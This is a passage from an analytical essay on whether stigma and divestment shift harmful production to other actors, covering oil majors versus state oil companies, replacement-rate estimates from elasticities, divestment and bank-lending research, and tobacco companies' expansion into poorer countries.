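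The majors are too small a part of the industry for their withdrawal to have raised the state companies' share of output much. In 2020 BP planned an unusually steep cut of 40% in its oil and gas output within ten years. If every major had done the same and state companies had replaced every barrel, the state share would have risen by about 5 percentage points.

A rise in state companies' share of production does not prove that they replaced what private companies cut. Suppose state and private companies each produce 50 units and the private companies cut back to 40. The state share rises from 50% to 56%, even though state companies produce no more than before and the replacement rate is 0.

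### The share fell after 2005

Most state control of oil dates from the 1970s. *IOCs to NOCs* (Davis, 2026) recounts that Argentina founded the first national oil company in the 1920s and Mexico followed in the 1930s, but that the boom came when nationalism spread through the producing countries. The "Seven Sisters", the Western companies that had dominated the industry, lost control of much of the world's oil. By 2010 the state companies of Saudi Arabia, Iran and Venezuela together had 21% of world production, while ExxonMobil, BP and Shell had 8%, according to the US government's *Who are the major players supplying the world oil market?* The fossil fuel divestment campaign began two years later, so it cannot explain that gap.

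The state share has fallen in the decades since. *Rystad's Take* (2025), from Rystad Energy, a consultancy that tracks oil fields, puts it at 61% of oil and gas output in 2005 and 49% in 2025. The main reason is American shale, which accounted for nearly all the growth in world production in recent years. The United States has no national oil company, so private companies did the drilling. The state share could have fallen this much without state companies producing any less, because 24% growth in the world total would have been enough if their output had stayed flat.

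Rystad Energy gives the share for only the first and last years, so it could have risen for part of the period. A sustained rise after 2010 seems unlikely, because most of the shale boom came later.

Comparing figures from different reports can easily suggest a rise that never happened. The IEA's *The Oil and Gas Industry in Energy Transitions* (2020) gives NOCs 45% of oil production in 2018, but it puts state companies with large foreign operations, such as Norway's Equinor and China's CNPC, in a separate group. Adding that group brings the state share to nearly 60% of crude oil. Compared with NRGI's 54% for 2025, the narrow figure implies that the state share rose nine points in seven years, while the broad one implies that it fell about five.

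Emissions data have a similar problem. Carbon Majors, a database that traces emissions to the companies that produced the fuel, lists state-owned entities as its largest group in 2023. This is partly the result of a bookkeeping change, because the database had begun to assign coal from China, Russia and several other countries to individual companies, the largest of which are state-owned.

### Cheap oil lasts longer

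Rystad Energy expects the state share to rise back above 50% by 2030 as shale growth slows, with the largest gains at Petrobras, Saudi Aramco, QatarEnergy, Abu Dhabi's ADNOC and China's CNPC and CNOOC. Costs and geology could produce that rise, or the 62% share NRGI gives for 2050, without any stigma, so neither figure is clear evidence of displacement.

State companies hold the reserves that are, on average, cheapest to develop and produce, and output from many of their fields declines slowly. Their share of the world's oil reserves is also larger than their share of its production, largely because their governments limit output to manage the market. As private companies deplete their more expensive fields, state companies will still have large reserves.

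Suppose each group produces 50 units today. State output falls by 3% a year and private output by 5%. After 25 years:

state output = 50 × 0.97²⁵ ≈ 23.3

private output = 50 × 0.95²⁵ ≈ 13.9

The state share is now 63%, about what NRGI expects for 2050, yet state output has fallen by more than half, and no company has sold a field or taken a rival's customers. NRGI does mention that state companies are taking on more of the world's assets as private firms scale back or sell. Its projection may therefore include some displacement, but the projected rise in the state share isn't evidence of that.

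Many state companies have no such advantage. NRGI estimates that about a quarter of the oil and gas investment that state companies planned for 2023 to 2032 may fail to break even if governments keep their existing climate pledges. The figure is over 80% for the state companies of Uganda and Cameroon. CSIS lists Mexico's Pemex, Algeria's Sonatrach and the Nigerian state company among those that could struggle to survive as their oil becomes uncompetitive and their foreign partners leave.

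A major's exit could reduce state output, because state companies lose a partner. In 2018 the majors owned about 10 million barrels a day of crude production but had stakes in fields that produced nearly 30 million. About 18% of the crude that state companies owned came from such fields. A company like Aramco can manage without a partner, but one that relies on a major for money and engineers may produce less once the major has gone.

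### What the shareholders wanted

The majors' crude output was falling before campaigners asked anyone to divest. By 2012 the combined output of Exxon, BP, Shell, Chevron and Total had fallen by about a quarter, although they were investing far more than before, according to OE Digital's *IOC production falls 25% in past 12 years*. This suggests they were probably having trouble finding oil rather than trying to leave the business.

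After the oil price fell in 2014, shareholders began to demand "capital discipline", which meant paying down debt, generating more cash and approving only projects that would be profitable at low prices. The IEA (2020) found that spending on oil and gas production in 2018 was more than a third below its 2014 peak. Much of that drop came from cheaper rigs and services, and activity fell by only about 12%. State companies generally cut less than the majors did, and Chinese ones increased their spending because their government ordered more domestic production.

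Climate pressure grew in the same years. Investors filed many more climate resolutions and demanded higher returns to hold oil company shares, and some banks restricted lending, though mainly for coal. The effects of this pressure are hard to separate from those of capital discipline, because investors who fear a carbon tax and investors tired of wasteful drilling both ask for fewer new fields. One way to distinguish them is to look at what the majors did when oil began to look more profitable than the alternatives.

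### The majors go back to oil

In 2023 BP softened its plan to cut output by 40%, and in February 2025 it dropped the plan. It then raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut more than $5 billion a year from its low-carbon plans. Rystad Energy's *The Majors' Portfolio Investments* (2026) describes how the majors reset their guidance on low-carbon spending. Wood Mackenzie's *Big IOCs* suggests that they may choose to hold production steady into the 2030s, when BP had once planned to produce far less.

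The stigma was evidently too weak to keep the majors away from oil once they expected it to bring better returns. It may have influenced them while renewable energy also looked like a good investment, but it did not persuade shareholders to accept lower profits for long. The majors had also pulled back less than they appeared to. By 2019 Shell and Total had targets for the emissions from everything they sold, but these were set per unit of energy, so a company could meet them by selling more electricity without pumping less oil. Chevron's targets covered only emissions from its own production.

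Stigma may still have had an effect, since the majors might have invested even more without it. They also still have financial reasons to hold back. Wood Mackenzie's *Global upstream* forecast oil below $60 a barrel in 2026 and an industry "shackled by capital discipline and financial constraints". NRGI reports that conflict in the Middle East then pushed the price above $100, which may tempt companies to drill whatever the public thinks of them. But if the majors' retreat was partial and lasted only a few years, it left little for state companies to take over.

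### The best and worst state companies

If state companies did replace the majors, their oil and gas would probably be somewhat dirtier. For state companies, the IEA (2020) attributes about 30% of total emissions to producing, processing and delivering the fuel, and the rest to burning it. For the majors the first figure is just under 20%. If burning the fuel causes 100 units of harm in both cases, these operations add about 43 units for a state company and 25 for a major:

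relative harm = 143 / 125 ≈ 1.14

Given that difference in emissions per unit of output, total emissions rise only if state companies replace more than about seven-eighths of the output the majors give up. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences in the mix of oil and gas.

It also uses an average, and state companies vary enormously. The table uses 2025 estimates from the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) to compare methane intensity, which is the methane that escapes during production relative to the oil and gas produced.

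| Country | Who produces most of the oil and gas | Methane intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | State company | Among the lowest in the world |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | State companies | Below the global average |
| United States | Private companies | Close to the global average |
| Algeria, Iran, Libya | State companies | Three to five times the level in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |
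| Venezuela | State company | Nearly six times the global average |

The best countries score more than 100 times better than the worst on methane emissions, according to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. Flaring also varies widely. Iran, Iraq and Algeria produce about 10% of the world's oil but account for 40% of the flaring. If every state company flared as little as Aramco, which built a system to collect the gas, total flaring by state companies would fall by roughly 90%.

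State ownership can hardly be the main cause, because state companies are at both the top and bottom of the table. Norway banned routine flaring in 1971 and has taxed flaring and venting since 2015. Sanctions keep Iran from buying some of the equipment it needs, and Iraq lacks the pipes and plants to use the gas it captures. The figures are also for countries rather than individual companies. The IEA estimates that state companies emit about 35 million tonnes of methane a year, but it assumes that each company performs like the average producer in its country. The estimate therefore cannot show whether a state company would run a particular field worse than Shell would.

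The effect of displacement depends on which state company takes over. Producing a barrel of oil probably leaks less methane in Saudi Arabia than in an average American field, but it leaks far more in Venezuela.

CSIS's *National Oil Companies, Climate Commitments, and Methane* found that state companies' climate targets had lagged those of publicly listed companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *National oil companies* judged state companies slower to move away from oil and gas than the majors and smaller private producers. Global Gas and Oil Network's *The Hidden Half*, which a campaign network commissioned, examined 33 state companies and found that none had a credible transition plan.

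State companies have promised more on methane. At the 2023 UN climate conference, 34 of them signed a charter to end routine flaring and cut methane to 0.2% of output by 2030. About half of state companies' output now comes from firms that have signed the charter or joined the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, a UN program for measuring and reporting leaks. The charter doesn't cover emissions from burning the fuel, and its methane target covers only the fields that a signatory operates. At first, only 17 of the charter's 52 signatories, state and private, belonged to the UN program, according to the IEA's *What did COP28 mean for methane*.

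### Which pressures reach a government's oil company

Divestment cannot affect a state oil company with no publicly traded shares. Aramco has sold some shares to the public since 2019, but the Saudi government still owns nearly all of the company and can outvote the other shareholders. State oil companies also fund much of their governments' spending. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Azerbaijan, the state company's revenue is equivalent to more than a third of GDP, so their ministers have far more to lose from falling production than from foreign disapproval.

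Lenders have more influence. *National oil companies & global finance* (Conway and Baxter, 2025) describes investors as a major and often overlooked reason why state companies act on climate. NRGI compared seven state producers in the Middle East and North Africa and found that the ones that raise money on international markets, such as Aramco, ADNOC and QatarEnergy, made stronger methane commitments than Sonatrach, which has little need for foreign investors. Aramco, ADNOC and QatarEnergy are also among the richest companies in the region, though NRGI thought wealth explained less of the difference than transparency, skills and politics did.

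Customers can also set conditions. From 2030 the European Union will require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a methane limit, whoever produced them. A state company that exceeds the limit may be able to sell elsewhere. China's oil and gas imports already have an average methane intensity of about 1.3%, compared with 1% for the European Union and 0.6% for Japan and South Korea.

Diplomacy has brought 159 countries into the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030. Russia, Iran, Algeria and Venezuela have not joined. Turkmenistan has, but its methane intensity is about as high as Venezuela's. Algeria had fewer very large leaks in 2025 even though it hasn't signed.

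Stigma could weaken the lenders' influence, because a bank can insist that a state company measure and repair its leaks only if it finances the company. Refusing all oil business might still help if it stopped a company from drilling. That is more likely with a poorer company such as Pemex, which has debts of more than $100 billion, than with Aramco, which has plenty of its own money. But the Mexican government has rescued Pemex several times in the past decade and would probably do so again.

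## How much withdrawn production and finance is replaced

When an oil major closes a field, Saudi Aramco or a private driller in Texas may sell more oil. They will seldom replace the whole loss, because they supply the extra oil only at a higher price, which some customers won't pay. Economists estimate the replacement rate for oil from how buyers and sellers respond to that price. When investors and banks abandon an industry, others may also take their place, and the effect then depends on whether the new money is expensive enough to change what the industry does.

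### Why others replace only part of a closed well

Oil from different countries sells at roughly the same price, so a cut anywhere raises the price everywhere. The higher price leads other producers to pump more and some customers to drive less or buy an electric car. The price stops rising when the extra production and the reduced consumption together equal the oil that left the market, and only the extra production counts as replacement.

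The supply elasticity, S, is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, D, is the percentage by which customers cut their use. (Economists usually write D as a negative number, but here it is positive.) If a company withdraws 1% of the world's oil and the price rises by p percent, then

S × p + D × p = 1, so p = 1 / (S + D).

Other producers supply S × p of the missing 1%, which means that

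replacement rate = S / (S + D).

With a supply elasticity of 0.6 and a demand elasticity of 0.3, the price rises by about 1.1%. Other producers replace two thirds of the missing oil, and customers do without the remaining third. Total harm then rises only if the replacement barrels are more than 1.5 times as harmful as the originals.

Other producers would replace every withdrawn barrel only if customers bought the same amount at any price, or if producers could supply any amount at today's price. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) call both assumptions implausible in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. They also reject the opposite extreme, that in the long run nothing replaces a barrel left in the ground for good. That conclusion follows from a 1931 model by the economist Harold Hotelling, in which owners eventually extract all their oil and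 a higher price changes only when they pump it. The evidence for the model is weak, and cheap alternatives could leave a lot of oil unused.

The formula works best for small cuts, because a large one could push the price to a level where producers and customers respond differently.

### Estimates for oil

Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) applied this reasoning to California in their brief *How limiting oil production could help California meet its climate goals* (2018). They estimate that other producers would replace 0.4 to 0.8 of each barrel the state left in the ground. Lord Leggatt cited the same range in the British oil case. Halving California's output would lower global emissions from burning oil by 8 to 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The brief also compares six studies, including one by Erickson and Lazarus, with results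 that average 0.5.

Prest and colleagues collected 21 published estimates of demand elasticity and nine of supply elasticity. The averages, 0.33 and 0.42, give a replacement rate of 56%. When the researchers drew pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times, the average rate was 57%, with a 95% range of about 36% to 79%.

Government figures can lead to a similar result. SEI points out that the US agency in charge of offshore drilling has used a supply elasticity of 0.45 and a demand elasticity of 0.4 for oil markets outside the United States. At those values, each extra barrel displaces only about half a barrel from other producers. The agency left the resulting increase in consumption out of its emissions estimate.

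| Source of the elasticities | Supply | Demand | Share replaced | Break-even relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEI, low end | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% | 2.5 |
| US offshore agency | 0.45 | 0.4 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Prest and colleagues, averages | 0.42 | 0.33 | 56% | 1.8 |
| SEI, high end | 1.0 | 0.25 | 80% | 1.25 |

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure responses over different periods. In the first few months, drivers keep their cars and oil companies have little time to drill, so both elasticities are close to zero and their ratio is hard to estimate. Prest and colleagues therefore use long-run values. They also halve elasticities that other researchers measured for gasoline, because crude oil makes up only about half of the price at the pump. Without this adjustment, the demand elasticity would be 0.66 instead of 0.33, and the replacement rate would be 39% instead of 56%.

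Researchers also have to assume how OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that tries to manage the market, would respond. If its members replaced every missing barrel to keep the price steady, a closure would not reduce the total supply of oil. SEI thinks this unlikely because OPEC has had trouble enforcing its production quotas.

The value of a policy depends heavily on the replacement rate. Resources for the Future's *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?* compares a high rate of leasing on US public land with half that rate. The additional leases would add about 1.2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2024 and 2050 if other producers cut back by 57% of the extra production. The increase would be 0.6 billion tonnes if they cut back by 79%, and 1.7 billion if they cut back by 36%.

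### When the replacement oil is dirtier

If 57% of withdrawn oil is replaced, the new oil would have to cause about 1.75 times the emissions per barrel of the old to cancel the emissions saved. Few substitutions come close to that ratio. Prest and colleagues used data on 586 oil and gas fields to estimate emissions from the well to the exhaust pipe. They found an average of 650 kilograms per barrel for Canada's oil sands and 480 for European oil. Even if oil sands replaced all the lost output of a European field, emissions per barrel would be only about 1.35 times as high.

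Per unit, state companies' oil and gas causes about 1.14 times the emissions of the majors', according to the IEA figures used earlier. If state companies alone replaced 57% of the production a major gave up, the replacement would cause about 35% less emissions than the original production, but people near the new wells could be worse off.

Closing a dirty oil field can cut emissions even if other producers replace all of its oil. SEI notes that a barrel from Midway-Sunset, a Californian field where producers inject steam to loosen heavy oil, causes 725 kilograms of emissions. A Saudi barrel causes 493, so replacing the Californian barrel with a Saudi one would cut emissions by about a third.

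Emissions fell in nearly 99% of the 1.53 million simulations that Prest and colleagues ran. But every simulation drew on the same few elasticity estimates, so this doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that closing a field reduces emissions. Four of the nine supply estimates share a co-author, and a fifth is Prest's own. The conclusion that other producers replace only part of the oil is much safer than the exact percentage.

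A cut also enriches the producers who stay. Severin Borenstein, an economist who opposed limits on California's oil, agreed that replacement was "almost certainly less than one-for-one" but objected that a higher price would transfer money from consumers to other oil producers. Erickson and Lazarus reply in *On oil imports and climate leadership* (2018) that this would be a serious problem only if the world failed to reduce its demand for oil. That is a weak answer for anyone who expects the world to fail, because a campaign could then reduce emissions while giving its least careful opponents more money to spend on drilling and lobbying.

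### The dispute in Norway

Norway's oil is relatively clean, so if Norway cuts production, replacement oil from elsewhere should offset more of the emissions saved. Vista Analyse's *Increased Norwegian oil production increases global emissions* estimates that each extra Norwegian barrel still adds a net 47 kilograms of emissions, or 90 in a world that is cutting emissions sharply. Rystad Energy reached a different conclusion in its report.

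Vista Analyse's main figure is surprisingly low. If other producers replaced 57% of an average European barrel with average oil from the rest of the world, the net effect would be about 184 kilograms, roughly four times Vista Analyse's figure. European oil's lower emissions explain only part of the difference from other estimates. The rest must come from a higher replacement rate or from effects that this simple formula omits, such as customers switching to other fuels.

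Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) found in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* that Norway could reduce global emissions most cheaply by getting about two thirds of the reduction from extracting less oil and the rest from cutting emissions at home. This split is based on the costs of the two policies. It is not a replacement rate, so it does not mean that others would replace one third of the oil.

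Tina Bru, then Norway's petroleum minister, called a cut in production "a complete dead end" that would bring very small reductions at a high cost, according to Science Norway. Her objection is stronger for more profitable fields, since SEI treats the cost of closing a field as the profit its owner gives up. In one group of Californian fields, that profit would be about $26 a barrel if oil sold for $89. At the net saving of 80 to 240 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel, closing them would cost $110 to $330 per tonne. At Vista Analyse's 47 kilograms, the same lost profit would amount to about $550 per tonne. A field that barely breaks even would cost little to close under any of these estimates.

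### Which drillers respond

The replacement rate does not show who supplies the new oil. *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* (Song, 2025) examined about 356,000 onshore wells drilled in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Before oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, publicly traded companies responded to price changes much as private companies did. From 2016 onward, a $1 rise in the oil price was associated with 1.5% more new oil wells at publicly traded companies and 2.9% more at private ones.

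The gap between public and private companies appeared mainly when oil was expensive. Public companies responded to price changes at least as strongly as private ones when oil was below about $55 a barrel, but hardly drilled more as the price rose above that.

Song found that the difference was not explained by private companies being short of money, because those backed by private equity also responded about twice as strongly as public companies. The gap also remained after controlling for company size. He suggests that large public companies hold back because extra drilling would raise what they pay for rigs and crews. Financial analysts reinforce this by praising companies that restrain their spending and criticizing those that don't.

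These analysts want higher profits, so their pressure is not evidence of stigma, but it still affects displacement. Suppose public companies drill 60 of every 100 new wells and private companies drill 40. After a $1 price rise, public companies add about 0.9 wells and private companies about 1.2, so private companies drill more than half of the additional wells. A campaign that makes a major oil company cut production may therefore shift drilling toward private companies.

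If the majors also sell fields to private companies, future supply could become more responsive to price, which would raise the replacement rate. Song's results do not show by how much, because he counts wells instead of barrels and covers only the United States.

### When investors shun a company

When investors sell a stigmatized company's shares to other investors, the company neither gains nor loses money from the sale. A divestment campaign can change the company's behavior through finance only if the new owners demand a higher return.

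Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner set out the standard model of what happens when some investors withdraw in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001). Some investors refuse to own polluting companies, and the rest care only about risk and return. The second group has to hold all the polluting companies' shares, which exposes them to more of those companies' risk than they would like. They therefore buy the shares only at a lower price, which gives them a higher expected return. The lower share price makes new capital cost more for the polluting companies.

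A simplified example shows why a small boycott has little effect. Suppose investors want an extra 5% a year for the risk of owning a company when everyone is willing to own it. If investors with 10% of the money refuse, the others must each hold about 1.11 times as much and want about 5.6%. If investors with 25% refuse, the others want about 6.7%. If cleaning up would cost the company the equivalent of 1.5 percentage points a year, it would do so under the larger boycott, which adds 1.7 points to its cost of capital, but not under the smaller one, which adds 0.6.

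Using numbers they considered realistic, Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner found that more than 20% of investors would have to refuse to hold polluting companies' shares before any of those companies reformed. They put the actual share of such investors at no more than 10%. The threshold depends on how expensive reform is, and for a coal company reform might mean giving up coal altogether. Such a company could win back investors more cheaply by selling its mines.

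*The Price of Sin* (2009), by Hong and Kacperczyk, found that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks fit the model's prediction. Pension funds and similar institutions held less of these "sin stocks" than of comparable shares, and investors who ignored the stigma earned roughly 3 percentage points more a year on them. Some of the extra return may have compensated for the risk of lawsuits, which itself results partly from public disapproval.

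A 3-percentage-point increase in the cost of capital could stop a new project. A factory that would return 10% a year is worth building if investors require 8%, but not if they require 11%. But established cigarette makers earn enough cash to pay for most of what they want to build, so a low share price does little to restrain them. It may restrain a young company that has to keep raising money more.

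Buyers of stigmatized factories also seem to pay less. Duchin and colleagues estimate that in sales of the most polluting plants, buyers gained about $400 million more in value than sellers did.

### When banks stop lending

Loans may be harder to replace than shareholders. A bank that has lent to a company for years knows its business, and a new lender has to spend time and money to learn as much. In *Can Finance Save the World?* (2022), Green and Vallee studied banks that adopted policies against financing coal. Coal companies that had depended on banks with strict policies borrowed less than other coal companies, did not fully replace the lost loans, and were more likely to close coal-fired power plants. This is good evidence that the replacement rate for bank finance can be below 1, at least where no large lender is ready to replace the banks that leave. Chinese state banks were such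 lenders for coal plants abroad for many years.

Kacperczyk and Peydró examined a wider range of industries in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (2021). When a bank committed to reducing the emissions it financed, its high-emitting borrowers received less credit. Their total debt and investment also fell, so other lenders had not fully replaced the lost credit. But the companies did not become noticeably cleaner, so lending restrictions seem better at shrinking an industry than at reducing how much it pollutes for its size.

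Hartzmark and Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) that raising the cost of capital for polluting companies can make them pollute more. A company short of money has a reason to keep an old plant running, because the plant earns cash now, while cleaner equipment takes years to pay for itself. Equipment that costs $100 million and saves $12 million a year is worth buying when capital costs 10%, but not when it costs 15%. Hartzmark and Shue found that higher financing costs led to large increases in pollution by already dirty companies, while cheaper finance for clean companies reduced pollution little because they had little left to cut.

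Their main measure is emissions relative to revenue, so their result can be consistent with Green and Vallee's. A lending ban can shrink a company without reducing total emissions. Suppose a company that emits 100 units shrinks by 20% after losing its loans, and its emissions per unit of output rise by 10%, so it now emits 88 units. If rivals replace 57% of the lost output at the company's original emissions rate, they add about 11, which brings the total almost back to 100. If the company's emissions per unit rise by 15% instead, the total reaches about 103.

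### Selling or staying to vote

An investor who sells also gives up a vote. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, compares what socially responsible people can achieve by leaving a company with what they can achieve as shareholders.

A shareholder who owns one millionth of a company would lose $100 if the company spent $100 million on a cleanup that prevented $150 million of harm to other people. The shareholder's vote on the cleanup matters only if it decides the result, and in that case a vote in favor produces a net benefit to society of $50 million. Someone who cares only slightly about other people might gladly give up $100 for that. If the shareholder sells instead, the share price hardly moves, and the buyer may vote against the cleanup.

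Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting achieves the best result for society if most shareholders are even slightly socially responsible. Selling or boycotting does so only if everybody is very socially responsible. If most shareholders are purely selfish, they will vote down a cleanup, and selling or boycotting becomes more effective, even if it does not solve the whole problem.

This supports staying invested only where shareholders have real power, which outside investors lack at Aramco and at private drilling companies. The wording of a proposal also matters, because if shareholders vote only for the company to lower its own emissions, managers can comply by selling a dirty plant, which will probably keep polluting as before.

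### Products without a world price

The oil formula assumes that a closure changes the price for buyers and producers everywhere. This is often untrue even of natural gas. Song left gas wells out of his main analysis because American gas trades at more than 100 local hubs, where prices depend on pipelines and local demand. Closing a gas well may raise the price in one region and have little effect in the next. Resources for the Future still applies the 57% oil rate to gas, so its gas results are less certain than its oil results.

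Cigarettes are even less like oil. Taxes make their price differ greatly between countries, and a company that leaves one country does not necessarily make cigarettes scarcer in another. Local rivals may be able to increase production quickly with little change in price, so the replacement rate could be close to 1. A cigarette company can also create demand by advertising to people who do not yet smoke. The formula takes demand as given, so it would miss both the harm of a company entering a new market and the benefit of it staying out.

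Frontier AI output has no standard unit like the barrel of oil. If one company withdrew, a rival with a finished model and enough chips could take over its customers within days, but might need months or years to replace its research. The replacement rates for customers and research would therefore differ, and neither can be calculated from the elasticity of oil.

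## Whether cigarettes moved to poorer countries because richer ones turned against them

Cigarette companies expanded in Asia, Eastern Europe and Africa in the same decades that smoking lost respectability in the United States and Western Europe. Many people think disapproval at home drove the companies abroad. In The Christian Science Monitor's *As sales slide in wealthy nations, tobacco ads target poor countries*, the public health researcher Anna Gilmore says that sales are falling in rich countries, so the industry's future profits depend on young people in poorer countries taking up smoking. The companies reply that they go where there is demand and follow local rules.

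Both could be true. But stigma caused the expansion only if the companies would have sold fewer cigarettes abroad had smoking stayed respectable at home.

### Trade threats in Asia

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose sanctions on countries that unfairly keep out American companies. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the government used this power to open the cigarette markets of Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, where domestic monopolies dominated sales.

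Thailand resisted the most. It had banned nearly all cigarette imports and all cigarette advertising, and in April 1989 American exporters asked the US government to act. The dispute went to arbitration under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Licit Trade in Tobacco Products*, the 1990 ruling struck down the import ban but let Thailand keep its high cigarette taxes and ban advertising, as long as it treated Thai and foreign brands alike.

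In *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia* (1996), Chaloupka and Laixuthai estimated how opening these markets affected smoking. They used annual data from 1970 to 1991 for the four countries and for six other Asian countries that had long restricted foreign cigarettes. They accounted for lasting differences between countries, such as a long habit of heavy smoking. American brands gained a much larger share of the four markets, mostly from smokers who switched from the monopolies' brands. Cigarette consumption per person in 1991 was nearly 10% higher than it would have been if the markets had stayed closed.

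A foreign company's sales therefore overstate the harm it adds. Suppose smokers in a closed market would have bought 100 packs from the state monopoly. After the market opens, they buy 110 packs, 30 of them American. Twenty of the American packs replace the monopoly's, and only 10 are extra.

The 10% estimate depends on whether smoking in the six closed markets shows what would have happened in the other four had they stayed closed. Those four included fast-growing economies such as South Korea's. The estimate is still plausible, because competition usually lowers prices and increases advertising. After Japan's market opened, smoking stopped declining among adults and rose among adolescent girls, according to a study summarized in *Framing international trade and chronic disease*.

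The foreign companies kept gaining market share for decades. *Tobacco industry globalization and global health governance* reports that their share of the South Korean market rose from 2.9% in 1988 to 41.7% in 2009. Philip Morris had none of the Thai market in 1991 and half of it by 2019, when it overtook the state monopoly.

### Buying the state's factories

Transnational tobacco companies entered the former Soviet Union by buying state tobacco companies. Ten of the 15 successor states privatized their tobacco industries in the 1990s, often because they desperately needed cash and the International Monetary Fund was encouraging them to sell state companies. By the end of 2000, transnational tobacco companies had invested more than $2.7 billion in the region. British American Tobacco supplied about a third of foreign direct investment in Uzbekistan between 1992 and 2000.

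Between 1991 and 2000, cigarette production rose by 96% in the former Soviet countries that received tobacco investment and by 11% in those that did not. Consumption across the region rose by 40%, mostly in the countries that received investment. The region still imported more cigarettes than it exported, so the new factories were not mainly supplying smokers outside the region.

The gap between 96% and 11% is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies chose where to invest and probably preferred countries where they expected sales to grow anyway. The Soviet economy was also collapsing in 1991, so some of the later growth was recovery from a bad year. Still, the investors brought modern machines, new brands and marketing, all of which would tend to increase smoking.

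Two studies seem to contradict this, but neither tested investment in cigarette factories. *The effects of tobacco taxation and pricing on the prevalence of smoking* found no significant effect of foreign investment on smoking in 24 African countries, and it notes the conflict with Gilmore and McKee's finding that investment raised tobacco production and consumption. It measured foreign investment of every kind, much of which went into services, and there is little reason to expect a foreign bank or telephone company to make people smoke. An earlier study of more than 80 countries, which the National Cancer Institute describes, also found no significant effect from general openness to foreign investment.

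### Smuggling, lobbying and advertising

Anna Gilmore and Martin McKee read hundreds of British American Tobacco's internal documents, which show part of how the company entered the former Soviet market. According to *New research reveals underhand activities by tobacco companies*, a summary from their university, LSHTM, the company used smuggling and took advantage of weak governments to establish first its imports and then its factories. It also advised governments on cigarette taxes in ways that suited itself and avoided competitive tenders for the factories it wanted.

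*Tobacco industry globalization and global health governance*, a review of 76 papers, describes how smuggling helped cigarette companies get around import bans and make their brands familiar before a market opened. Smuggling also weakened the case for strict rules, because governments feared that such rules would only feed the illegal trade. More than half of the papers concern the industry's influence on policy. In Hungary, for example, companies that took part in privatizing the state monopoly also lobbied against strict regulation.

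Between 2009 and 2012, researchers walked one kilometer in each of 462 communities in 16 countries and counted the tobacco advertisements and shops. They saw 81 times as many advertisements per community in the low-income countries (India, Pakistan and Zimbabwe) as in the high-income ones (Canada, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates), according to LSHTM's *Poor countries are hardest hit by tobacco marketing*. The Christian Science Monitor misreported this as 81% more, a far smaller difference.

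The figure of 81 is very uncertain, and plausible values start at about 4. The ratio can be huge even if poor countries have only a few advertisements, because rich countries have almost none left. For example, one advertisement per walk in India and one in every 81 walks in Sweden would give a ratio of 81.

In interviews with nearly 12,000 people, Savell, Gilmore and colleagues found that the odds of having noticed traditional tobacco marketing in the previous six months were about 10 times higher in the low-income countries than in the high-income ones, although the plausible range ran from just above 1 to 77. According to the University of Bath's *Poor countries are hardest hit by tobacco marketing*, 64.2% of selected shops in the low-income countries sold single cigarettes, compared with 2.8% in the high-income ones. Selling cigarettes singly makes them affordable to children.

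These results are consistent with companies advertising where it is still legal. They don't show that companies moved their advertising from Sweden to India, because the researchers visited each place during only one period and counted every company's advertisements. Many of the advertisements in India may have been for Indian brands, since no transnational company dominates the market there.

### The 1999 sale and the 2008 split

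Two American companies later separated their foreign cigarette businesses from their domestic ones. In 1999 RJR Nabisco sold its cigarette business outside the United States, including Camel, Winston and Salem, to Japan Tobacco for about $8 billion. R.J. Reynolds went on selling those brands to Americans. The sale moved the foreign business from a company that answered to American shareholders to one about two-thirds owned by the Japanese government. Japan Tobacco was also the successor to the monopoly whose market the US government had forced open in the 1980s.

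RJR Nabisco had been deep in debt since a buyout a decade earlier, and said it would use the money from selling its foreign business to reduce that debt. It also split its American cigarette business from its Nabisco food business, because investors thought the threat of smokers' lawsuits was lowering the value of the whole company. Those lawsuits came partly from public anger at the industry, so stigma may have contributed to the breakup. But the debt would have been a good reason to sell the foreign business even without stigma.

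In March 2008 Altria, the parent of Philip Morris, gave its shareholders all the shares in Philip Morris International and kept Philip Morris USA. Altria said the split would let each company concentrate on its own market and help the international one grow faster. The split also put more distance between the international business and American courts and regulators, which would have appealed to managers even if they didn't say so.

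On the day of the split, the same people owned both companies and the same factories made the same cigarettes. In the formula, the replacement rate was 1 and relative harm was about 1. Harm could have risen afterwards if Philip Morris International marketed more aggressively once American politicians and juries mattered less to it, but the split alone isn't evidence that it did. Both deals also came after the companies had established themselves in Asia and Eastern Europe, so neither can explain their expansion there.

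### Who sells the cigarettes now

The big companies have slightly strengthened their position in poorer countries since then. The table uses sales data for 90 countries to show the combined share of the four largest private or listed transnational companies and China National Tobacco Corporation, the Chinese state monopoly.

| Measure | 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share in 39 high-income countries | 86.0% | 88.8% |
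| Average share in 51 low- and middle-income countries | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Share of all cigarettes sold in the 90 countries | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Chinese monopoly's share of all cigarettes sold | 45.2% | 52.0% |

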